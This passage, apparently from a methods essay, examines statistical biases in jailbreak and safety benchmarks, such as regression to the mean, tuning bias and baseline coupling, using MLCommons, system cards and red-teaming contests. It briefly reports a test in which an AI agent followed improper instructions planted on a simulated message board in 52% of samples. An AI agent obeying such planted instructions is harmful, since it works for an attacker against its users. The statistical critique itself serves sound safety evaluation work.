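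Regression to the mean doesn't require anything to pull scores towards the middle. The formula also works backwards, so cases chosen for an extreme second score will, on average, have had less extreme first scores. Regression affects scores both above and below the mean, so it can make either a defence or an attack appear to work when it has no effect.

### Keeping the successes or keeping the refusals

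Suppose an attack's chance of success follows a Beta(1, 3) distribution across prompts, so most prompts have a low chance and a few have a high one. The mean is 25% and the variance is 0.0375. A single attempt scores 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the reliability of one attempt is 0.0375 / 0.1875 = 0.2.

The evaluators try the attack once on each of 1,000 prompts, sort the prompts by result, and then run everything again without changing anything.

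| Prompts kept | Expected number | First run | Expected rerun | What the change looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 250 | 100% | 25 + 0.2 × 75 = 40% | A defence worth 60 points |
| Model refused | 750 | 0% | 25 − 0.2 × 25 = 20% | An attack worth 20 points |
| All | 1,000 | 25% | 25% | No change |

The rerun produces 100 successes in the first group and 150 in the second, so the total is still 250.

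A developer testing a new filter might reasonably start with the 250 prompts that worked, since attacks that fail don't need blocking. But on these prompts, a filter that does nothing will appear to cut the ASR by 60%, from 100% to 40%. A filter that halves every prompt's chance of success will take the ASR from 100% to 20%, an apparent reduction of 80% instead of 50%. A researcher testing a new attack might just as reasonably start with the 750 refusals, but even a useless attack will appear to succeed on a fifth of them.

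A stricter rule for keeping prompts reduces regression to the mean but does not eliminate it. With this distribution, prompts on which the attack succeeded in all of n attempts have an expected success rate of (1 + n) / (4 + n) on the next attempt. That is 57% after three attempts and 79% after ten, so prompts on which the attack succeeded ten times out of ten would still show an expected fall of 21 points.

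### Choosing the best version of an attack

Attacks usually have settings, such as the wording of a template or the number of examples in a prompt, and researchers try several before choosing one. Suppose they test ten configurations, each with a true ASR of 30%, on separate sets of 15 prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of 11.8 points, and the highest of the ten will average 7.3 successes out of 15, or about 49%. On new prompts, the configuration that scored highest will average 30%.

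With 150 prompts per configuration, the winner would score only about 36%. The bias is also smaller if all ten configurations use the same prompts, because an easy set of prompts then raises every configuration's score without favouring any one of them. If the configurations really differ, part of the winner's lead is real and will remain on a retest.

Developers who tune a defence and keep the version with the best results also tend to underestimate its ASR. If the ten rates came from ten equally good versions of a filter, each with a true ASR of 30%, the lowest measured ASR would be about 13%.

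### How MLCommons chose its seeds

The MLCommons benchmark selected both its prompts and its attacks by their results. The 264 seeds came from a public set of about 12,000 prompts. The team ran these on twelve systems and kept the prompts for which the automated judge rated at least two systems' answers unsafe. For each hazard, they ranked the remaining prompts by the number of safe answers and took the top 75, from which two reviewers picked 24 that were clear and easy to transform. Maple and colleagues wanted prompts that could produce harm but that most systems still handled safely, so that an attack could turn safe answers into unsafe ones.

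Every seed therefore had an unsafe rate of at least 2 in 12, or 16.7%, when the team selected it. When the team later ran the seeds without attacks on the eight systems in the benchmark, the overall rate was 11.08%. For Violent Crimes it was 1.56%, or 3 unsafe responses out of 192, compared with at least 32 at the selection rate. Regression to the mean would produce such a drop, although the eight systems may also have been safer than the twelve used for screening.

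Errors by the judge could account for some of the fall. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers to plain prompts. A prompt that all twelve systems answer safely then has about a 12% chance of getting two or more flags. Most prompts that pass this way will have exactly two flags, so they will be at the top when prompts are ranked by their number of safe answers. Keeping only prompts that barely passed the threshold therefore makes the selection unusually sensitive to error.

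The team avoided the worst consequence by remeasuring the baseline after selection. If they had used the screening results as the baseline, the gap between baseline and attack would have been at most 2 points instead of 7.57, and the models would have looked much more resilient than they were. The new baseline removes the luck of the screening run, but it doesn't make the seeds typical. Choosing prompts that most systems refuse leaves more room for an attack to raise the rate of unsafe answers, which makes the attacks look stronger. Dropping prompts that fewer than two systems answered unsafely has the opposite effect. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the seeds are not a random sample of each hazard, but they don't measure the net effect. Running the attacks on a random sample of the original 12,000 prompts would show it.

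### How MLCommons tuned its attacks

MLCommons picked its most successful attack configurations in trials on three models, using about 15 development prompts. It kept these prompts out of the benchmark, so the published results don't include the inflated trial score of a lucky configuration. This is the right protection against the best-of-ten problem.

Maple and colleagues also intended to keep the models used for tuning separate from those evaluated, but Qwen2.5-7B was both one of the three tuning models and one of the eight systems evaluated. One attack also used Qwen to generate prompts, an overlap they noticed only after running the benchmark. They say that Qwen's Resilience Gap may be biased upward, which would make the attacks look more effective and Qwen look worse relative to the other systems.

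They give an upper limit for part of the bias. The attack that used Qwen to generate prompts supplied about one eleventh of Qwen's responses under attack. If R is Qwen's unsafe rate under attack, leaving that attack out could lower R by at most (1 − R) / 10, or 7 points when R is 30%. They conclude that this would not change Qwen's grade. But the limit covers only that attack. Tuning on Qwen may have favoured all eleven, and nobody has measured that effect. Qwen is also one of three systems in the smaller size class, so every 3 points of bias in its gap adds 1 point to that class's mean gap, which is about 21 points.

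Some evidence suggests that selecting prompts by their success against one model does little to disadvantage related models. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) generated a large pool of jailbreak prompts, ranked them by how many of four small development models they broke, and kept the top 500. To test for bias, they removed the Llama models from the development set, rebuilt the benchmark and checked the scores of other Llama models. They did the same for Gemma. The four attack success rates they report all fell, as they would if there were a bias, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and only one model's rank changed, by one place. However, the test covered only relatives of the development models, so it does not measure the bias against a model used for both development and evaluation, as Qwen was.

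The study also shows that selecting prompts by their results can produce a real improvement. The chosen prompts had an average success rate of 81.8% on evaluation models that weren't used in the selection, against 53.1% for prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Luck in the selection run can't explain this 29-point difference, because it involved none of these models. But the share of model pairs that the benchmark could clearly separate fell from 86.7% to 71.1%, because models are harder to tell apart on prompts that break nearly all of them.

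### Test sets built from an older model's failures

Developers also collect cases where their current models failed and test the next model on them. This is a sensible way to check whether known faults remain, but it favours the new model, and rerunning the old model on the same cases only partly removes that advantage.

Suppose an old and a new model are equally safe. Their failure probabilities follow the same Beta(1, 3) distribution and correlate at 0.5 across prompts. The developer tests the old model once on each prompt and keeps the prompts on which it failed. If the developer reruns the old model on these prompts, it will fail on 40% of them, 15 points above its average. The new model shares only half of that excess, so it will fail on 25 + 0.5 × 15 = 32.5%. Compared with the old model's original failure rate of 100% on these prompts, the new model seems to have improved by 67.5 points.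 Compared with the rerun, it still seems to have improved by 7.5 points, because the selected prompts reflect the old model's real weaknesses as well as its bad luck.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several tests of this kind. Its Production Benchmarks are difficult conversations built around cases that existing models handled badly. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety evaluations. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, but the card doesn't estimate how much the choice of cases favours Astra over Sol, which readers also need to know.

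That advantage doesn't guarantee a better score. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model scored below GPT-5.4 Thinking in six of the nine Production Benchmark categories, although most of the declines were not statistically significant. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the oldest of the four models compared, scored lowest in seven categories. Either real progress or a test set with more of the oldest model's failures would produce that pattern.

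The bias towards the newer model is clearer in Astra's static jailbreak tests. OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models, and says it therefore expected those models to refuse less often. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps to show that Astra didn't simply learn to recognise particular attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the prompts were still aimed at Astra's predecessors.

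A separate test with adaptive attackers is fairer because the attackers tailor their attacks to the model being tested, based on its answers. Astra also improved on the earlier models in this test, which is better evidence of progress than the static test results.

A similar question arises over a test in which a simulated message board carried improper instructions for AI agents. Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none, but OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour. If the developers judged those revisions by Sol's responses, the test would fit Sol's weaknesses better than Astra's.

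### Attacks collected in public contests

Public red-teaming contests, in which volunteers compete to break models for prizes, are another source of test prompts. In one such contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded, or about 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The rate for individual models ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark built from successful attacks. The researchers rechecked the attacks with a stricter judge, which should have removed some that had been counted as successes by mistake. They then sampled up to five for each combination of model and target behaviour, giving 4,700 attacks, and replayed them on 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model.

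Those figures overstate the chance that an ordinary attempt will work, which was nearer 3.4% in the contest, but they are well below the 100% that the attacks scored when they were selected. Some of that fall is regression to the mean, and some arises because most of the attacks were found on a different model. Separating the two effects requires replaying attacks on the models they originally broke. The researchers ran that comparison and found that success was highest in those replays, but they present it as evidence about how attacks transfer between models and don't use it to estimate the effect of selection.

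Models from the contest are at a disadvantage against newer ones in this benchmark, but the design keeps it small. Each model could contribute at most five attacks for each of the 44 behaviours, or 220 of the 4,700 attacks, which is under 5%. Even if all of a model's own attacks succeeded against it and it would otherwise have resisted them all, the average attack success rate against it over the whole set would rise by less than 5 points. Attacks found on closely related models could add to this. The attacks also worked on two models outside the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, so they can't all have been flukes.

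OpenAI used a later collection of Gray Swan attacks to compare its own models. On 1,810 attacks, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The attacks came from contests in the first quarter and April of 2026. OpenAI released Sol after GPT-5.5, which came out in late April, and Astra in September, so contestants probably developed most of the attacks against older models. That makes the comparison fairer than one using attacks developed against Sol.

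The comparison could still favour the newer model for another reason. Gray Swan gave the laboratories that sponsored its 2025 contest all the attacks so they could build tests for their next models. A developer with the same access to later contests would have had more time to learn from the attacks before releasing Astra than before releasing Sol. The published comparison doesn't measure either effect.

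In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a contest with 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. They published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. This set would be especially misleading for ranking Qwen against the closed models, which would look safer because of how the attacks were selected. On a rerun, Qwen's attack success rate should fall from 100% and the closed models' rates should rise from zero, even if none of the models had changed.

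### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to measure on fresh prompts, drawn from the same source without looking at any results. This removes the bias, but it can require a very large sample when failures are rare. If a model fails on one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one failure, too few to show whether a defence works. In such cases it is reasonable to choose known failures, provided the baseline score doesn't come from the run used to select them.

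They can use a rerun baseline instead. In the Beta example, the developer would run the 250 successful prompts again without the filter, find a rate of 40%, and compare the filtered rate with that. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* applied the same idea to drugs that prevent exercise from narrowing the airways, testing whether patients with the worst initial results benefited most. The slope relating improvement to the initial result was −0.691. For the 45 participants who had taken two tests on placebo, the slope between those tests was −0.153, so regression to the mean could explain only a modest part of the pattern.

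A rerun also captures other changes between measurements. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking answer a sample of its own production conversations again, the estimated rates of unsafe output sometimes differed from those in the original data. The sample was chosen to be broadly representative of traffic, so the differences probably came from the testing process rather than from selection. Comparing GPT-5.5 with the original data would have mixed these differences with any difference between the models.

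A rerun does not help if the software always returns the same answer to the same prompt, since the 100% would repeat. The luck would then come from the exact wording, so evaluators would need to test paraphrases. A rerun also does not correct a comparison between two models when only one of them was used to choose the prompts. Evaluators can instead collect failures from both models in the same way and report the results for each half of the set.

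Evaluators can use an untreated control model when they cannot do a direct rerun, for instance because the original version of a product no longer exists. They select prompts on the control model by the same rule, add no defence to it, and subtract the change in its results from the change in the defended model's results. This works only if both models regress by the same amount, which requires similar average rates and similar reliability. Chance differences in the initial scores can still mislead. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* gives the example of a useless acupuncture treatment whose patients happen to start with worse scores than the control group. Comparing changes makes the treatment look helpful, while comparing final scores makes it look harmful. The recommended analysis adjusts the final scores for the initial ones.

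*Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* discusses crossover trials, in which each patient receives both the treatment and the control in separate periods. Such trials can be impractical when the treatment has lasting effects. The design is easier to use with AI models that start each conversation afresh, because one run doesn't affect the next. Evaluators can run every prompt with and without the defence, in random order, as many times as their budget allows.

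The standard protection when choosing an attack or a filter is to use separate runs for selecting and measuring. New runs on the same prompts remove the luck of individual responses, but new prompts are needed to test whether the winner works on prompts in general. Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step, which makes researchers more likely to pick an inferior configuration. The protection also weakens if they return to the measurement set after each disappointing result and try another configuration, because that set then becomes part of the selection.

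Shrinkage corrects the estimate without new data by moving an extreme score towards the mean. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes* found eight papers that propose analytical corrections for regression to the mean. Several of these corrections shrink a patient's observed score according to the correlation between the first and second measurements, as in the formula above. If the prompts' success rates follow a Beta(1, 3) distribution, the corrected success rate is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 4), so a prompt with one success in one attempt gets a rate of 40% instead of 100%.

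The correction is accurate only if the estimates of the population mean and the reliability are accurate. With a reliability of 0.2, the corrected score for a prompt that scored 100% is 40% if the population mean is 25%, but about 23% if the mean is 3.4%, as in the 2025 contest. When the mean is unknown, Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, try a range of plausible values and find those for which a treatment effect would remain. Evaluators could do the same, and the range of plausible means would be much narrower if benchmark developers published results for the prompts they rejected as well as the ones they kept.

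## How the starting rate affects the size of the change

Measuring a fresh baseline removes the effect of luck in the selection run, but it doesn't make two changes comparable if they start from different rates. An attack that takes one model from 2% to 12% and another from 45% to 55% adds 10 points to both, yet it multiplies the rate of harmful responses by six on the first model and by about 1.2 on the second. If evaluators plot changes against baselines, the two will usually correlate even if the attack affects every model in the same way, because each change is calculated by subtracting the baseline.

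### Floors and ceilings

A rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Vicuna answered 98% of plain requests harmfully in Luo and Han's tests, so no attack could have raised its rate by more than 2 points. These limits also distort changes well before a rate reaches them. For example, an attack that multiplies the odds of a harmful response by four on every model would raise a 50% rate by 30 points but a 90% rate by only about 7.

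| Baseline | Rate under attack | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 30.8% | 20.8 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 80.0% | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 | 1.1 |

Measured in percentage points, the attack looks ten times as strong on the model that starts at 50% as on the one that starts at 1%, but measured as a ratio, it looks strongest on the model that starts at 1%. Ratios are also unstable when the starting rate is close to zero. If a 1% baseline comes from 2 harmful responses to 200 prompts, one more harmful response in the baseline would cut the ratio by a third.

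A ceiling can also create a correlation between the size of the change and a third variable. *Right hemisphere atrophy rate associates with naming recovery* followed stroke patients who took a 30-item naming test. Patients with larger strokes appeared to recover more (a correlation of 0.41 among 62 patients), the opposite of what one would expect. But many patients with small strokes had started near the maximum score and had little room to improve. Among the 34 patients who began below 25, the correlation was 0.25 and no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample explains some of the lost significance, so the comparison suggests a ceiling effect but doesn't prove one. A safety evaluator who found that small models "degrade less" would need to make the same check if many of the small models were already answering most plain requests.

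### Scales that rank two defences differently

Suppose defence A cuts ASR from 80% to 40% in one test, and defence B cuts it from 20% to 5% in another.

| Measure | Defence A | Defence B | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 40 points | 15 points | A |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 75% | B |
| Odds ratio | 0.17 | 0.21 | A |

The absolute difference is useful to a service operator who expects a certain number of attacks. For every 100 attempts like those in the tests, A prevents 40 harmful responses and B prevents 15. Doctors often convert the absolute difference into a "number needed to treat", which is its reciprocal. Here, that is 2.5 attempts per harmful response prevented for A and 6.7 for B. Ebrahim (2001), in *The use of numbers needed to treat derived from systematic reviews*, warns that this number changes with anything that affects the baseline risk, including the choice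 of patients. Operators whose attackers are less skilled than the testers can expect fewer prevented responses per 100 attempts.

Smith and Egger (1994), in *Who benefits from medical interventions?*, argue for absolute differences using the example of a treatment that lowers a risk from 5% to 3%. Calling this a 40% reduction is accurate, but a clinician may find the 2-percentage-point difference more useful.

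Relative reduction is more informative when an attacker keeps trying. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is 1/ASR. Defence A doubles that number, from 1.25 to 2.5, while B quadruples it, from 5 to 20.

The odds ratio is mainly useful for predicting what a defence would do at a different baseline, because the predicted rate always stays between 0% and 100%. However, the ratio may not stay constant across baselines. For example, a developer might want to know how A would have performed in B's test, where the undefended ASR was 20%. If A's odds ratio stayed the same, the ASR would fall to 4%, slightly better than B's 5%. If its relative reduction stayed the same, the ASR would fall to only 10%, twice B's rate. Its 40-point reduction can't carry over, because the ASR would be negative. The choice between A and B therefore depends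 on an assumption that neither test has examined. Running both defences against the same attacks on the same model would remove the need for that assumption.

### Mathematical coupling

Evaluators may also want to know whether attacks do more damage to systems that start out safe. This is hard to judge from the correlation between each system's baseline, B, and its gap, A − B (where A is the rate under attack), because B appears in both quantities with opposite signs. This problem is called mathematical coupling.

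If s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two rates and r is the correlation between them,

correlation of B with (A − B) = (r s_A − s_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B).

If the two rates are unrelated and equally spread out, r is 0 and the formula gives a correlation of −1/√2, or about −0.71. This is because a system with a high baseline will usually have an attacked rate closer to the average, so its gap will usually be low. If r is 0.5 and the spreads are still equal, the correlation is −0.50. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues, 2022) therefore rejects the standard test of whether such a correlation differs from zero. It suggests comparing the correlation with the value that would arise if the spread had not changed.

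Percentage changes have the same problem. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) proposes a different null hypothesis for them, that the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) stays the same. If an attack multiplied every system's rate by the same factor, it would multiply the mean and the standard deviation by that factor too, so their ratio would not change.

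### Oldham's method and its limits

In 1962 the statistician P. D. Oldham proposed correlating the change with the average of the two scores instead of with the first score. The covariance between them is

Cov[A − B, (A + B)/2] = (s_A² − s_B²) / 2.

Oldham's method gives a correlation of zero whenever the baseline and attacked rates are equally spread out, however strongly the two rates correlate with each other. It therefore tests whether the systems became more or less alike under attack. If the attacked rates are less spread out than the baselines, the correlation is negative, which suggests that systems with low baselines rose more. Random error of equal size in both rates adds equally to both variances, so it cancels in the difference between them.

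Measurement error doesn't cancel if it differs between the baseline and attacked rates. An evaluator who measures the baseline on 100 prompts and the attacked rate on 1,000 will find more spread at baseline, even if the true spreads are equal. The method also doesn't show whether a floor or ceiling reduced the spread of the scores.

The most disputed weakness of Oldham's method appears when an attack affects some systems more than others for reasons unrelated to their baselines. Suppose true baselines and true gaps are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance of the attacked rates is then 100 + 100 = 200, twice that of the baselines, and Oldham's correlation is +0.45. This would mislead someone who wants to know whether the baseline predicts the gap, since the correct value is zero. But the gap also correlates with the attacked rate at 0.71, and Oldham's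 method treats the baseline and attacked rates symmetrically, so it gives a value between 0 and 0.71. The positive result correctly indicates that the attack increased the spread between systems.

Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, tested the alternatives on simulated body-mass measurements for samples of 500 children. In their main scenario, the true correlation between starting value and change was +0.6. The crude correlation was always too low. Oldham's method missed the true value in most scenarios because, they explain, it estimates the correlation between change and the value halfway through the period rather than the starting value.

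Blomqvist's method came out right on average. It starts with the slope from a regression of change on baseline and corrects it for measurement error:

corrected slope = (observed slope + e) / (1 − e),

where *e* is the share of the baseline's observed variance that is error. The result is only as good as the estimate of *e*, and the method assumes that errors in the two conditions are unrelated. Chiolero and colleagues also tried measuring the baseline twice, using one measurement to calculate the change and the other to predict it. This stops the same error from entering both quantities, but error in the predictor still pulls the estimate towards zero. A second baseline run is usually cheap for a language model, and it also provides the estimate of *e* that Blomqvist's method needs.

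### The eleven hazards in the MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues publish rates for each hazard, pooled across the eight systems. Here they are in order of baseline.

| Hazard | Baseline unsafe rate (%) | Unsafe rate under attack (%) | Resilience Gap (points) | Average of the two rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 | 9.1 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 | 10.8 |
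| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 | 10.0 |
| Sex-Related Crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 | 12.1 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 | 14.7 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 | 15.6 |
| Intellectual Property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 | 18.4 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 | 15.1 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 | 19.8 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 | 19.2 |
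| Sexual Content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 | 19.0 |

Hazards with lower baselines mostly show larger gaps. Maple and colleagues explain that an attack has more refusals to bypass when systems refuse plainly stated requests more often. They also caution that rates with high baselines have less room to rise.

The correlations that follow are new calculations from the published rates, and Maple and colleagues don't report them. Across the eleven hazards, the rates have a variance of 39.1 squared points at baseline and 6.5 under attack, and their covariance is 8.0. The variance of the gap is therefore 39.1 + 6.5 − 2 × 8.0 = 29.6.

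- Baseline with attacked rate: 8.0 / √(39.1 × 6.5) = 0.50
- Baseline with gap: (8.0 − 39.1) / √(39.1 × 29.6) = −0.91
- Average with gap (Oldham): the covariance is (6.5 − 39.1) / 2 = −16.3 and the variance of the average is (39.1 + 6.5 + 2 × 8.0) / 4 = 15.4, so the correlation is −16.3 / √(15.4 × 29.6) = −0.76

Coupling alone doesn't explain the correlation of −0.91 between baseline and gap. If the attacks had left the spread unchanged, a correlation of 0.50 between the two rates would have produced a correlation of −0.50 between baseline and gap. Oldham's correlation of −0.76 is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.006), but the test treats the hazards as independent, and the same eight systems answered all of them. Percentage changes show the same pattern, since the coefficient of variation fell from 0.56 to 0.14.

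Sampling error at baseline doesn't explain much of the correlation between baseline and gap either, at least if the responses are independent. Violent Crimes has the lowest baseline, 1.56%, which is only 3 unsafe responses out of 192, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 4.5%. The ratio between its two rates is therefore very uncertain, but dropping it changes the correlation only from −0.91 to −0.89, and Oldham's correlation from −0.76 to −0.70. Across all the hazards, sampling error would account for about 5 of the 39.1 squared percentage points of baseline variance, and Blomqvist's correction for it changes the slope of gap on baseline only from −0.80 to −0.77. The error would be larger if the eight systems tended to fail on the same seeds, but even four times the error variance would leave a slope of −0.59, which is still substantial.

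The explanation about refusal is too vague to test as it stands, so suppose an attack bypasses the same share of refusals for every hazard. Plain requests got a safe response 88.92% of the time, and the overall gap of 7.57 points is 8.5% of that figure. Bypassing 8.5% of refusals everywhere would give Violent Crimes a gap of 8.4 points and Sexual Content a gap of 6.8, a range of 1.6 points. The actual gaps span 17.75 points, so having more refusals to bypass, or more room to rise, explains about a tenth of the range. The explanation would account for the rest only if the attacks brought all the hazards to a similar unsafe rate, wherever they started.

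A long dispute over stroke recovery concerned the same pattern. The proportional recovery rule holds that most patients regain about 70% of the movement they could possibly regain, and its supporters cited strong correlations between initial impairment and improvement. *Recovery after stroke* calls such a correlation spurious when it is stronger than the one between the initial and final scores. In the MLCommons data these correlations are 0.91 and 0.50, so the first would count as spurious by that test. Goldsmith and colleagues reply that a large fall in variance is evidence that something real happened. In their simulation, patients' final scores were unrelated to their initial ones but had only 0.16 times the variance, so the initial scores still predicted how much each patient changed. The MLCommons ratio is 0.17.

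Goldsmith and colleagues have the better argument on whether the variance truly fell, but that doesn't establish why it fell. Attacks may override safety training that developers had made stronger for some hazards than for others. Alternatively, the judge may raise more false alarms on disguised responses, at a similar rate for every hazard, which would bring the rates under attack closer together without any change in the models' behaviour. Pooling the systems could also hide differences between them, because the smaller ones had much larger gaps. The hazard table isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Human labels for a random sample of responses in each hazard and condition would test the explanation about the judge, and results by system and hazard would show whether the rates also move closer together within individual systems.

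Ranking hazards from largest to smallest Resilience Gap mostly ranks them from lowest to highest baseline unsafe rate. Violent Crimes has the largest gap but the third-lowest unsafe rate under attack. A developer looking for where users are most likely to obtain harmful content would start with Intellectual Property, which has the highest unsafe rate under attack.

### Treatment benefit and underlying risk

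Medical researchers met this problem when they combined trials of the same treatment. To find out whether sicker patients benefited more, they plotted each trial's treatment benefit against the rate of bad outcomes in its control group. *The relation between treatment benefit and underlying risk in meta-analysis* (Sharp, Thompson and Altman, 1996) showed that this analysis can be seriously misleading, especially when the trials are small or their true risks differ little.

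Suppose 20 papers test a filter that lowers the true ASR by exactly 20 points. The true undefended rates, or baselines, vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each paper measures each rate on 50 freshly drawn prompts. The measured baseline then has an error variance of about 50 squared points and a true variance of 100, so its reliability is 0.67. A paper that overestimates its baseline also tends to overestimate the reduction. If the reduction is regressed on the measured baseline, this error produces a false slope of 1 minus the reliability, or 0.33. A paper whose measured baseline is 15 points higher will therefore appear to show 5 points more benefit, on average. With 500 prompts per rate, the difference would be only 0.7 points.

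Sharp and colleagues also criticise two supposed improvements, both of which remain biased in most circumstances. One replaces the control group's rate with the average of the control and treated rates, much as Oldham's method does. The other, the L'Abbé plot, shows the treated rate against the control rate. This avoids using the control rate twice, but error in the control rate still flattens the slope.

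Later models treat the true control risk as an unknown quantity that each trial measures with error. *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* gives the usual form,

η = β₀ + β₁ξ + ε,

where ξ is the true risk in a trial's control group, η is the risk in its treatment group, and ε is variation that the control risk doesn't explain. On the log-odds scale, a β₁ of 1 means that the treatment's odds ratio doesn't depend on the starting risk. This separates a real dependence on risk from the false slope in the 20-paper example, where a corrected model on the plain percentage scale should find a β₁ close to 1. Sharp and Thompson developed one such model that can also estimate the level of risk at which a treatment stops helping and starts to harm, together with a margin of error. In their example, the results held up when they changed the prior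 assumptions and when they dropped the assumption of a straight-line relationship.

These models need an estimate of each trial's error, and they work poorly with few trials. Sharp and colleagues preferred to avoid the problem by relating the benefit to characteristics that doctors measured in patients at the start. A safety evaluator could likewise test whether the gap depends on an AI model's size or training method, since neither contains the error in the model's baseline.

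### Lord's paradox

To compare groups of models, evaluators can either subtract each model's baseline or use regression to compare models that have the same baseline. In 1967 the psychologist Frederic Lord pointed out that two statisticians could each apply one of these methods to the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

Suppose models from family 1 average 10% at baseline and 30% under attack, while those from family 2 average 30% and 50%. Within each family, a model with a baseline 1 point higher has an attacked rate 0.5 points higher, on average. Both families rose by 20 points, so subtraction finds no difference between them. Regression predicts what each family's attacked rate would be at a common baseline, such as 20%. That is 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 35% for family 1 and 50 − 0.5 × 10 = 45% for family 2, so family 2 looks 10 points worse. In general,

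adjusted difference = (difference in attacked rates) − β × (difference in baselines).

Regression estimates β, the coefficient on the starting rate, from the data, and here the estimate is 0.5. Subtracting the starting rate from the attacked rate sets β to 1. Comparing attacked rates without adjustment sets β to 0, which makes family 2 look 20 points worse.

Both calculations are correct. Subtraction shows whether one family degraded more than the other. Regression is useful to a buyer who has shortlisted two models with equal baselines, one from each family, and wants to know which will do worse under attack. In this example, the buyer should expect the model from family 2 to do worse, because its 20% baseline was low for its family.

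The meaning of the 10-point difference also depends on why β is below 1. If every model's true rate rises by exactly 20 points and noisy baselines alone reduce β to 0.5, the difference is not evidence that the attack affects the two families differently. It arises because each model regresses towards its family's average. The buyer's prediction still holds, but only because the model from family 2 probably had a lucky baseline run.

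The conflict between subtraction and regression largely disappears in a randomised experiment. If evaluators randomly assign prompts to be run with or without a filter, the two sets of prompts have the same expected difficulty, and both methods estimate the same effect. In *Do not adjust for the baseline value in observational studies*, Lydersen and Skovlund recommend regression for randomised experiments because it has the most statistical power. They warn that regression answers a different research question from subtraction when the groups differ systematically from the start. Most comparisons between models involve such groups, because models are not randomly assigned to developers or size classes.

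### Effective robustness in image classification

Computer vision researchers have built a delta metric that uses regression in place of subtraction. They test image classifiers on a familiar set of photographs and then on a new set collected differently, where accuracy usually falls. Classifiers that do better on the first set also tend to do better on the second, and across many models the relationship is close to a straight line once both accuracies are on the log-odds scale. Taori and colleagues used this line in 2020 to define effective robustness:

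effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − accuracy predicted from the original set.

If ordinary models with 75% accuracy on the original set average 63% on the new one, a model that scores 75% and 68% has an effective robustness of 5 points, because its accuracy drops by 7 points instead of the usual 12. Taori and colleagues found that most techniques intended to make classifiers robust left their effective robustness close to zero, while training on larger and more varied data sometimes raised it.

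CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, later appeared far above the line. In 2023 Shi and colleagues argued that the comparison was unfair because the original test set was usually ImageNet, which resembled the training data of the ordinary classifiers but not that of CLIP. Classifiers trained on ImageNet score especially well on it, which makes their drop on other test sets look worse. When Shi and colleagues predicted accuracy from several test sets that together covered all the models' training data, the advantage of CLIP and similar models shrank.

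The same objection would apply to safety evaluations. A developer may have trained a model on requests much like the benchmark's plain prompts, which lowers the model's baseline without making it safer in general. The model's rate under attack will then look too high for that baseline, even if a rival with a higher baseline is no harder to break.

The MLCommons hazards show how much adjusting for the baseline can change a ranking. A straight line fitted to the eleven hazards predicts an attacked rate of 16.4% plus 0.20 points for each point of baseline. Violent Crimes has the largest Resilience Gap but falls almost exactly on the line. Intellectual Property is furthest above it, by 3.4 points, and Suicide & Self-Harm is furthest below, by 3.2. With only eleven hazards, each one affects the line, and a different set would give different residuals. Ranking models this way would require many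 more than the eight systems in the benchmark, and a decision about which systems count as ordinary.

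## Differences in graders, attempts and settings between the two measurements

Subtraction and regression both assume that the two rates differ only because of the attack or defence under test. Evaluators can easily break that assumption by giving the attack more tries than the baseline, using a judge that makes more mistakes in one condition, or copying a baseline from a paper that ran the model differently. Any of these can create a delta even when the attack or defence has no effect.

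### When two success rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of ASRs is meaningful if their estimands are comparable and each ASR is a valid measurement of its own estimand.

They define an estimand through a threat model, an idea from computer security. The threat model specifies what counts as a harmful response, which population of harmful goals the attacker might pursue, and conditions such as the attacker's resources and access. These choices and the rule for counting attempts define the probability of success that the attack success rate (ASR) estimates. The judge and the prompts are imperfect stand-ins for the definition of harm and the population of goals.

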